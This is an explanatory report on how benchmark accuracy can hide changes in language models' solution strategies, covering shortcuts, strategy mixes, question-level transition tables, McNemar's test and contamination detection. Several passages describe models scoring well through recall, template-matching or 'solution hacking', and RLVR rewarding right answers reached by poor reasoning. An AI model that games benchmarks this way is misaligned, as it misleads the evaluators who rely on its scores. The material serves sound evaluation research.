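# Detecting changes in how AI models solve problems when benchmark accuracy does not show them

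## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Reasoning benchmarks contain questions that should take several steps to answer, such as school word problems, competition mathematics or graduate-level science. When a laboratory announces that a new training method has improved reasoning, its evidence is usually a higher score on these benchmarks.

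In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the known answer. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly, so the score stands in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and that only about half came with any evidence of construct validity.

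### From a solution to a score

Each benchmark item consists of a question and a reference answer. The model receives the question and writes a solution. A program then finds the final answer in that text and compares it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For N questions, with Cᵢ as the mark on question i:

final-answer accuracy = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's final answer matches the reference answer. The rest of the solution, including how the model reached that answer, does not affect the score.

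A benchmark score depends partly on how the final answer is extracted from the model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a program reads the answer from a box that the model puts around it, and a rule-based grader checks whether it equals the reference. For GSM8K, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, takes the final number the model produces. A model that solves a problem but writes the result in an unexpected format can be marked wrong, so training that teaches only the format can raise a score.

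Scores also depend on chance, because models usually draw each token at random from probabilities they compute. The same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Pass@1 is the accuracy with one attempt per question, often averaged over many runs. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, so it can be much higher. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, of at least one success in eight. If the new model is allowed more attempts than the old one, the comparison partly measures the effect of the extra attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names this mismatch as one reason why published gains shrink on re-examination.

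Chance affects scores more on small benchmarks. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A three-point rise on 30 questions may therefore be due to chance alone. They recommend averaging over at least ten runs, but only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

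Most current reasoning models write a long text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026) describes how researchers first prompted models for the answer alone, then found that an instruction such as "think step by step" made models write out intermediate steps, which often improved results in arithmetic and logic. The model produces the trace by the same token-by-token prediction as the answer, and the trace is evidence about how the model reached that answer, not a log of the computation.

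### Four routes to one answer

A benchmark might ask "What is the largest solution of x² = 5x?", with the reference answer 5. A model can reach 5 in at least four ways.

- It can use the quadratic formula. Rewriting the equation as x² − 5x = 0 gives x = (5 ± √25)/2, so the solutions are 0 and 5, and the larger is 5.
- It can try the integers from 1 upwards. At 4 the two sides are 16 and 20; at 5 both are 25, and the model stops.
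- It can recall the answer, because the question and its solution stood in the training data.
- It can follow a familiar template. Many textbook equations have a common factor on both sides that the solver cancels, and cancelling x here leaves x = 5.

*Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) uses the same equation as an example of a plausible but wrong step. Dividing by x assumes that x is not 0, so it loses the solution x = 0. This doesn't affect the answer when the question asks for the largest solution.

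Each route is a solution strategy, the method a model uses to answer a given question. The formula route is a derivation, a sequence of valid steps that by itself establishes the answer. Cancelling x because the equation looks like others is pattern interpolation, in which the model produces an answer from the question's resemblance to training examples, without carrying out the steps that would establish it. Recall here depends on contamination, the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on the benchmark without using the ability the benchmark's makers meant to test. If they meant to test whether a model can solve quadratics, then recalling, cancelling and stopping at the first integer that fits are all shortcuts.

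Whether a technique such as trying integers counts as a shortcut depends on its role in the argument. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts the quadratic formula with trying values, and calls the illegitimate cases "solution hacking". It accepts testing candidates when trial is a recognised method for the task and the search covers every possibility. A model that found both 0 and 5, and added that a quadratic has at most two solutions, would have given a complete derivation.

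All four strategies earn the same mark on the original question. Changing the equation separates some of them:

| Strategy | x² = 5x | x² = 7x | x² = −5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Trying 1, 2, 3, … | 5 | 7 | none found |
| Repeating the recalled answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cancelling x | 5 | 7 | −5 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Replacing 5 with 7 detects only a model that recalls the answer. A model that recalls the cancelling template can still solve the new version, so success on new numbers does not by itself show that the model derived anything.

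Derivation and interpolation may also be two ends of a range rather than separate kinds, as Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. Cancelling a factor is a valid step wherever that factor is not zero, and practised human solvers also rely on resemblance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both use pattern matching for everyday causal problems because it suits the problems they tend to meet. Careful readers can therefore disagree about how to classify a solution that falls between derivation and interpolation.

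### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

This concern predates reasoning models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied systems that decide whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the systems answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a system that learned it would seldom be wrong on those examples. McCoy and colleagues then built test sentences on which this rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong label. Four systems with high scores on the standard test mostly scored below 10% on these sentences, where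 guessing would have given 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. On pictures with the original layout, a rule based on shape and a rule based on position get the same score, so testing on more of those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses.

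These experiments tested classifiers from 2019 and 2020, which picked a label without writing out a solution, so the results are poor evidence about how current models solve problems. But their logical point still holds for any test whose questions resemble the training data.

### How training can change the method

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. That text contains both worked procedures and finished answers, and a model can draw on either. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller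 model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did. The influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, and the same documents tended to influence responses to other questions of the same type. The mathematical questions were simple, such as two-step arithmetic and linear equations, and the models answered them reliably. Models might draw more on remembered answers for harder questions.

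Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here the examples are questions with worked solutions, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a central question is still whether this teaches reasoning or only its outward form. Both seem to happen. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a mathematics benchmark and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a coding one, which suggests that it had learned general habits such as backtracking. Weaker models trained on the same solutions mostly learned to write longer answers. The variety of the examples also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou,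 Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that larger fine-tuning sets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that models then used those methods more often on tasks outside mathematics.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding final answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* introduced the name. The model writes a solution to a training question, and a program compares the final answer with the reference. In that report a right answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the rewarded text more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model:

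objective = average of [reward − β × distance from the starting model]

Here β sets the weight of the penalty, and the distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. The reward is based on the same comparison as the benchmark score, so it does not measure how the model reached its answer either. A lucky correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that accuracy can rise under RLVR without the answer depending more on the trace.

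*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which copies of a small model got similar scores using different methods. The problems used an artificial arithmetic and were of two types: carrying out a series of operations, and finding the unknown number that a series started from. Some copies were fine-tuned on solutions that work forwards, some on solutions that work backwards, and some on a mixture. All scored about 80% overall. The forward copies were nearly perfect on the first type and reached 60–65% on the second, the backward copies showed the reverse pattern, and the mixed copies picked a direction at random. RLVR on longer problems then raised the mixed copies to at least 95% on both types, mainly because they learned which direction suited which problem. The other copies had only one direction to use and levelled off at about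 60% and 50%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge during RLVR, but they studied one small model on an invented task, which is not enough to settle whether RLVR can produce new strategies. Tu and colleagues describe a wider dispute over whether RLVR adds ability or mainly makes a model select its better existing behaviour more often. Gaps between trained and untrained models often narrow when both get the same number of attempts, which supports the selection view. But some longer training runs have produced solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model did not reach.

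### Two questions about a reported gain

Anyone judging a reported gain has to determine separately whether the model's method changed and whether the gain carries over to new questions. If a model makes fewer slips with the quadratic formula, its method is the same and the gain will probably carry over. If it has learned to recall the test answers, its method has changed and the gain is limited to that test. A model that switches from cancelling x to using the formula has also changed its method, but it may show no gain on the original benchmark. A model can also raise its score by answering more questions. In one comparison by Tu and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and its RLVR-trained counterpart left only 63, while their accuracy on the questions both attempted was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively.

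To find out whether a gain carries over, evaluators can check for contamination by searching the training data for the benchmark questions or by probing the model for signs that it was trained on them. They can also run a perturbation test, which compares a model's results on the original questions with its results on versions changed in a controlled way, like the equations with 7 and −5 above.

Finding out how a model solves problems requires other procedures. Evaluators can sort its written solutions by strategy, either by hand or with a judge model, a language model that labels or grades another model's solutions. If the model writes no useful reasoning, its pattern of errors may still reveal its strategy. Once evaluators have identified the strategies, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much of a score change comes from the strategy mix (the share of questions on which the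 model uses each strategy) and how much comes from within-strategy accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly when it uses a given strategy). Researchers can also cut or alter the written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. They can grade the derivation and report derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly with a solution that graders do not judge to be a shortcut. If they have access to the model's internal workings and to copies saved during training, they can look for the point at which its computation changed.

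## How accuracy can stay the same while strategies change

Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's solutions by strategy and puts each solution in exactly one category. The model's final-answer accuracy is then a weighted average over the categories:

final-answer accuracy = s₁ × a₁ + s₂ × a₂ + … + s_K × a_K

Here K is the number of strategies, s₁ is the share of questions on which the model uses strategy 1, and a₁ is its accuracy on those questions. The shares add up to 1 and together are called the strategy mix, while a₁ to a_K are called the within-strategy accuracies. The equation holds however the model works and however the evaluator draws the categories, because it is only a sum of the correct answers in each category.

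A model that samples its output may use different strategies on the same question in different runs. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes a model's responses to a question as a mixture, in which each strategy has a probability given the question, and each response has a probability given the question and the strategy. For repeated runs, each share in the equation is the fraction of runs that use a given strategy.

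Two models that answer the same 100 questions can reach the same score with very different mixes:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derives | 80 questions, 60 right (75%) | 40 questions, 30 right (75%) |
| Interpolates | 20 questions, 10 right (50%) | 60 questions, 40 right (66.7%) |
| Score | 70% | 70% |
| Score if interpolation falls to 20% | 60 + 4 = 64% | 30 + 12 = 42% |

The last row shows hypothetical new questions that look less like the training data. Derivation still gives the right answer 75% of the time, but interpolation now does so only 20% of the time. Each model's overall accuracy falls by the share of questions it interpolates multiplied by the drop in its interpolation accuracy, or 0.2 × 30 = 6 points for Model 1 and 0.6 × 46.7 = 28 points for Model 2.

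An evaluator could not have determined the model's mix of strategies from the original score of 70%, because the score depends on both how often the model uses each strategy and how often each one succeeds. Even if the evaluator knew that derivation succeeds 75% of the time, many mixes would fit. For example, a model would score 70% if it derived on 90% of questions and interpolated on the rest with 25% accuracy, or if it always interpolated with 70% accuracy.

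Within-strategy accuracy also depends on which questions the model handles with each strategy. If Model 1 derives answers only when the derivation is short, its 75% accuracy on those questions is weak evidence of how accurately it would derive answers to the other 20.

### Siegler's study of children's addition

Psychologists had the same problem with averages when they studied how children add. For about 15 years they had accepted the "min model" of first and second graders, in which a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". If children add this way, solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America found this pattern, both in individual children and in groups.

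*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a study that recorded the children's solution times and also asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times again fitted the straight line, but the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most reported at least three.

Children may misreport what they did, so Siegler split the solution times by reported strategy. When children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%. Random or invented reports would not have produced such a clear difference. Still, in a later experiment by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

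These data are times, but averaging works the same way for accuracies. An average that fits one strategy is weak evidence that the solver mostly uses that strategy.

The children's mix of strategies also varied with the problems. They counted up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1, where it takes a single step, than on 5 + 5. When Siegler and Jenkins introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, the children's use of the min strategy rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting. A language model's mix may also shift with the questions. The figures of 64% and 42% above are based on a fixed mix, so a model that switched to derivation on unfamiliar questions would lose less accuracy.

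### Three causes of a flat score

**Offsetting changes.** If Model 2 is a later version of Model 1, training has made it use its less accurate strategy more often but has also made that strategy more accurate, and the two effects cancel. A standard calculation can quantify each effect. Further training on many similar questions could plausibly cause both. Gains on some types of question can also cancel losses on others, as they did for the forward and backward copies in the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

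Two strategies can agree on every test question. Cancelling x and using the quadratic formula both gave the right answer for x² = 5x and x² = 7x, so a model using any mix of the two would get the same score on a benchmark of such equations.

A change of strategy that leaves the answer the same may also be harmless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a competition problem that asks how many towers of 8 cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube out. One solution notes that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all 9 cubes, since the ninth cube is whichever is left, so the count is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another counts the towers separately for each colour of missing cube and adds the results, 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Both solutions derive the answer, so a model that switched from one to the other would change its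 strategy without risking lower accuracy on new questions.

A model that already scores near 100% can change strategies with little effect on its score. For example, a model that scores 98% while using each of two strategies on half the questions must be at least 96% accurate with both. If those accuracies hold, dropping either strategy would change the score by at most two points. At 100%, under the same condition, any mix of the two strategies would give the same score. Researchers have observed small networks changing their method after reaching perfect accuracy on their training data.

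Models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in how many solution strategies they can produce. Yang and colleagues gave four leading models of early 2026 a set of 80 competition problems, and all four solved between 95% and 100% of them. They then asked each model to solve every problem in as many distinct ways as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152, GPT-5.4 produced 151, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110. A reference set drawn from human solutions contained 217. The experiment measured what the models can produce on request, which may differ from what they do when asked only for the answer.

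Harder questions can lower a near-perfect score, but they can distinguish two strategies only if the strategies give different answers to some of them.

### Comparing two versions question by question

When accuracy stays the same, the easiest check uses only the marks the evaluator already has. It compares the old and new versions' marks on each question and counts the changes in a transition table.

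Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, did this for several pairs of open models. One pair was Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, successive 8-billion-parameter models from Meta. Both chose an option directly, without writing out reasoning, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. Sheng and Lu report how many answers went from right to wrong and that accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The other cells follow from those figures, to within a question or so:

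| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 right | 674 | 277 | 951 |
| Llama 3 wrong | 259 | 1,790 | 2,049 |
| Total | 933 | 2,067 | 3,000 |

The change in accuracy depends only on the two cells where the versions differ:

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N = (259 − 277) / 3,000 = −0.6 points

The net loss was 18 correct answers, but 536 answers, about 18% of the benchmark, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two models with these accuracies would differ on about 43% of questions if each were right on a random set. A modest gain can hide even more turnover. In the same study, Mistral 7B gained 1.8 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, between versions 0.2 and 0.3, but the new version missed 248 of the 449 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

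Some answers may also have changed among the 1,790 questions that both Llama versions got wrong, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting its accuracy. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such switches by testing each model on 1,700 multiple-choice questions before and after reversing the order of the options. GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers, gained 62 and swapped one wrong answer for another 52 times. AutoTrust-JEV-9B, a smaller model built to choose among given options, lost 167, gained 170 and made 377 swaps. GPT-6.1-sol had a net gain of six right answers and AutoTrust-JEV-9B a net gain of three, but they changed their choices on 10% and 42% of the questions, respectively.

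Different models with similar scores disagree at least as much. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and found that pairs gave different answers on 16% to 66% of questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B differed on 241 questions in Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, although their scores were only one question apart.

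### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether one version is right more often than the other on the questions where their marks differ. If neither version were better, each would be equally likely to be right on any of those questions.

Yang and colleagues used the test to check whether asking for several strategies made Claude Opus 4.6 less accurate. The model solved 8 problems only when asked for a single solution and 1 problem only when asked for several. The chance that 9 fair coin flips split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 20/512, or about 0.039. The drop is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

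This calculation uses only the questions on which the two sides disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test using an invented case with the same 8-to-1 split among only 20 questions. The p-value is 0.039 in both cases, although the accuracy difference is 35 percentage points in the invented case and about 9 in Yang and colleagues' 80 problems.

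For larger counts, evaluators often use an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies it when at least 25 marks differ, and keeps the exact calculation for smaller numbers. With b and c as the two counts of changed marks, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For the two Llama versions, this gives (18 − 1)²/536, or about 0.54, with a p-value of about 0.46. The difference is therefore not evidence that either version is more accurate. With 536 changed marks, the net difference would have to reach 48 questions, or 1.6 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

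McNemar's test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so the high p-value does not show that the two versions behave alike. The p-value would be much the same for 5 gains and 5 losses as for 500 of each. An evaluator should therefore report both counts next to the p-value.

### Separating change from noise

Some marks would change between runs even without an update. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each run, its mark on that question differs between two independent runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p = 0.5. A transition table built from one sampled run of each version therefore combines these chance changes with the effects of the update.

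Running the old version twice and comparing the two runs in a transition table shows how much its answers change by chance. Turnover between versions is meaningful only where it exceeds this baseline. Song and colleagues used a similar control for their reordering experiment, sending each question eight times in its original order. Twelve models built to choose among given options repeated the same choice all eight times on 92% to 100% of questions. When the eight presentations included seven reorderings, the models failed at least once on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Chance variation between runs cannot explain a difference that large.

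With more runs, researchers can judge each question separately. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each and calculated each version's success rate on every question. Cacioli then borrowed a rule that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. Under this rule, a change counts as reliable if dividing it by its standard error gives a result above 1.96 or below −1.96.

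Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between the two Llama versions. The new version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Sheng and Lu had measured a small fall in accuracy for the same pair, using different questions and a single answer to each. Cacioli shuffled the version labels to see what gains and losses chance would produce. The Llama gains and losses both exceeded that level, but between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 only the gains did.

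Cacioli also checked how well a single run would detect these changes, with each version always choosing its most probable next token. That comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42%), often because the success rate had moved without changing whether the single answer was correct. Setting a model to produce the same output every time makes a comparison repeatable, but the result can still be misleading.

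Repeated runs also make it possible to detect smaller differences in overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the evaluator treats them as coming from separate sets of questions. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

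### What the transitions leave open

Even when answers flip reliably between right and wrong, the model may not have adopted a new method. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been compressed by storing their numbers less precisely to save memory, which teaches a model nothing new. Accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

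Dutta and colleagues attribute the flips to near-ties, where a model gives its two leading options almost the same probability and a small disturbance can swap them. Wrong answers tend to have narrower margins than right ones, so they change more often. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become right, which roughly offsets the right answers that are lost. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) likewise finds that flips after reordering are concentrated in questions whose two leading options are close in probability.

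Disagreement alone does not show that two models reason differently, because a model can choose without randomness between answers it scored almost equally. This caution also applies to the disagreements that Yang and Wang measured, which they argue are systematic because the prompts were fixed and the models' choices were not random.

When models write longer answers, small mistakes can change an answer from right to wrong or back. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026, *The Illusion of Robustness*) placed thousands of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers with and without them. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 2.1 points overall, but it fell by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the errors on questions where accuracy had moved by more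 than 20 points. Calculation mistakes, which a model can make while following the same method as before, made up 62% of the errors that the extra words introduced. Another 25% involved a wrong rule, and 6% came from solving the wrong problem. Some of the errors in these last two groups may reflect a change of approach, but knowing only whether each answer was right or wrong is not enough to identify them.

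The opposite failure is harder to notice, because a model can change its method while its mark on every question stays the same. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at successive points in their reasoning and made them answer. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the models gave the same answer at every point as they had with no reasoning. If one version of a model answered such questions immediately and the next reasoned through them at length, the transition table would record no change.

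The table is still useful for deciding which solutions to read. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 had improved in economics, law and psychology but deteriorated in physics. Clusters like these are a better place to look for a new method than flips scattered across subjects. The sample should also include questions that both versions answered correctly, because a switch between strategies that give the same answer can appear only in the solutions.

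## Checking whether the test questions were in the training data

Evaluators can check both the training data and the model's behaviour for signs of contamination. Contamination can raise a score even when the model recalls no answers, because the model learns how to answer the test questions from training questions that closely resemble them. The method an evaluator should use depends on the kind of contamination.

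### Kinds of contamination

Suppose the test question is again "What is the largest solution of x² = 5x?". Each kind of contamination makes a different strategy possible:

| What the model met in training | Strategy this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The question without an answer | No recall of the answer; only the wording is familiar |
| The question with the answer 5 | Recalling the answer |
| The question with a worked solution | Recalling the solution, which then reads like a derivation |
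| A paraphrase or translation with the answer | Recalling the answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| A close variant, such as x² = 7x, with a solution | Reusing the template, or applying a method learned from it |
| The question as an RLVR exercise | Whichever strategy earned the reward |

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. Paraphrases and many close variants fit this definition. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds other forms of contamination, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data, which can all remain after a laboratory has deleted the original question.

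Because RLVR rewards any right answer, it may strengthen a poor method. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions models failed to learn from, the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer was much worse from the start and stayed poor during training.

Developers sometimes train models on test questions deliberately. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic trained the model on public training and test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, so it reported scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

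### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. This requires access to the data, which most laboratories do not publish. The search typically looks for long runs of words or characters that appear in both a test question and the training text. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Searching for long runs misses reworded questions, but shortening the runs causes the search to flag ordinary phrases.

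*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search that also accepts similar, extra or missing words. It extends a phrase one word at a time and drops any version that does not occur in the training text. This lets it search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and it found contamination that exact matching had missed. It still relies on the question's word order, so it can miss a thoroughly reworded copy.

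Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked out the training items closest to each test question. A judge model labelled which of these were semantic duplicates. It labelled at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. The researchers also applied the filters that laboratories had published, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

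These figures depend on the judge, which wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs in a check against human labels. One flagged pair marks a test question as contaminated, so with 100 candidates per question, errors at that rate would mark almost every question. A stronger model therefore rechecked the flagged pairs. For MBPP, about 40% of a sample of close matches were duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate would produce. The search also found that Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

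Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the other half. It did not rise on a separate set of detective stories, but this is a weak control because the model scored close to chance there. In a more realistic test, the 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each chosen question. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the rewritten versions. Comparing leaked and unleaked questions from the same benchmark can therefore show no gap even when the leak has raised accuracy on both.

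### Asking the model to complete a question

If the training data are secret, an evaluator who can only send prompts can still give the model the first part of a test question and ask it to continue. A word-for-word continuation suggests that the model has seen the text. Qwen models continue many MATH-500 questions word for word. But some endings are easy to guess. A model that continues "What is the largest solution of x² =" with "5x" may have chosen a common textbook equation. Running the same test on newly written questions shows how often the model guesses the ending correctly without having seen the question.

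OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more elaborate check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported problem, and the fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the reference fix. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the key new condition in another fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the affected code word for word.

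GPT-5 could see the reference fixes and might have revealed them in its prompts, so a judge model checked the prompts for leaks. Genuine recall may also come from somewhere other than the benchmark. In the Claude example, the fix deleted the quoted comment, so the model could have learned the comment from an old copy of the project. A failed attempt to elicit recall is even weaker evidence that the questions were not in the training data, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.

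### Measuring how predictable the text is

Likelihood-based tests look for a fainter trace. Pretraining and fine-tuning both raise the probability that a model gives to its training text, so an unusually predictable question may be one it has seen. The simplest test averages the logarithm of the probability of each token:

score = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)] / T

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Another test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens. It assumes that text seen in training contains few tokens that the model rates as very improbable. Both tests need token probabilities, which many commercial services provide only in part.

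Researchers usually judge a contamination detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen contaminated question a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

These tests work poorly on pretraining data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because a text that appears once in a huge training set has little detectable effect on the model, and because texts outside the set overlap heavily with texts in it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that near-copies also make it unclear whether a text counts as "in" the training data.

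Earlier reports that detectors worked were partly due to badly chosen comparisons. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets used to test detectors. A simple classifier found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts by counting words, without using the language model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) makes the same criticism. If the unseen texts are newer, for example, a detector can succeed by recognising their age. An evaluator comparing an old benchmark with a new one faces the same risk.

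### Detecting contamination after RLVR

Training for reasoning makes contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. It averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a copy trained without those questions. Several likelihood-based detectors reached an AUC of about 0.73. After further reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on clean questions, every detector did worse, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for the clean one.

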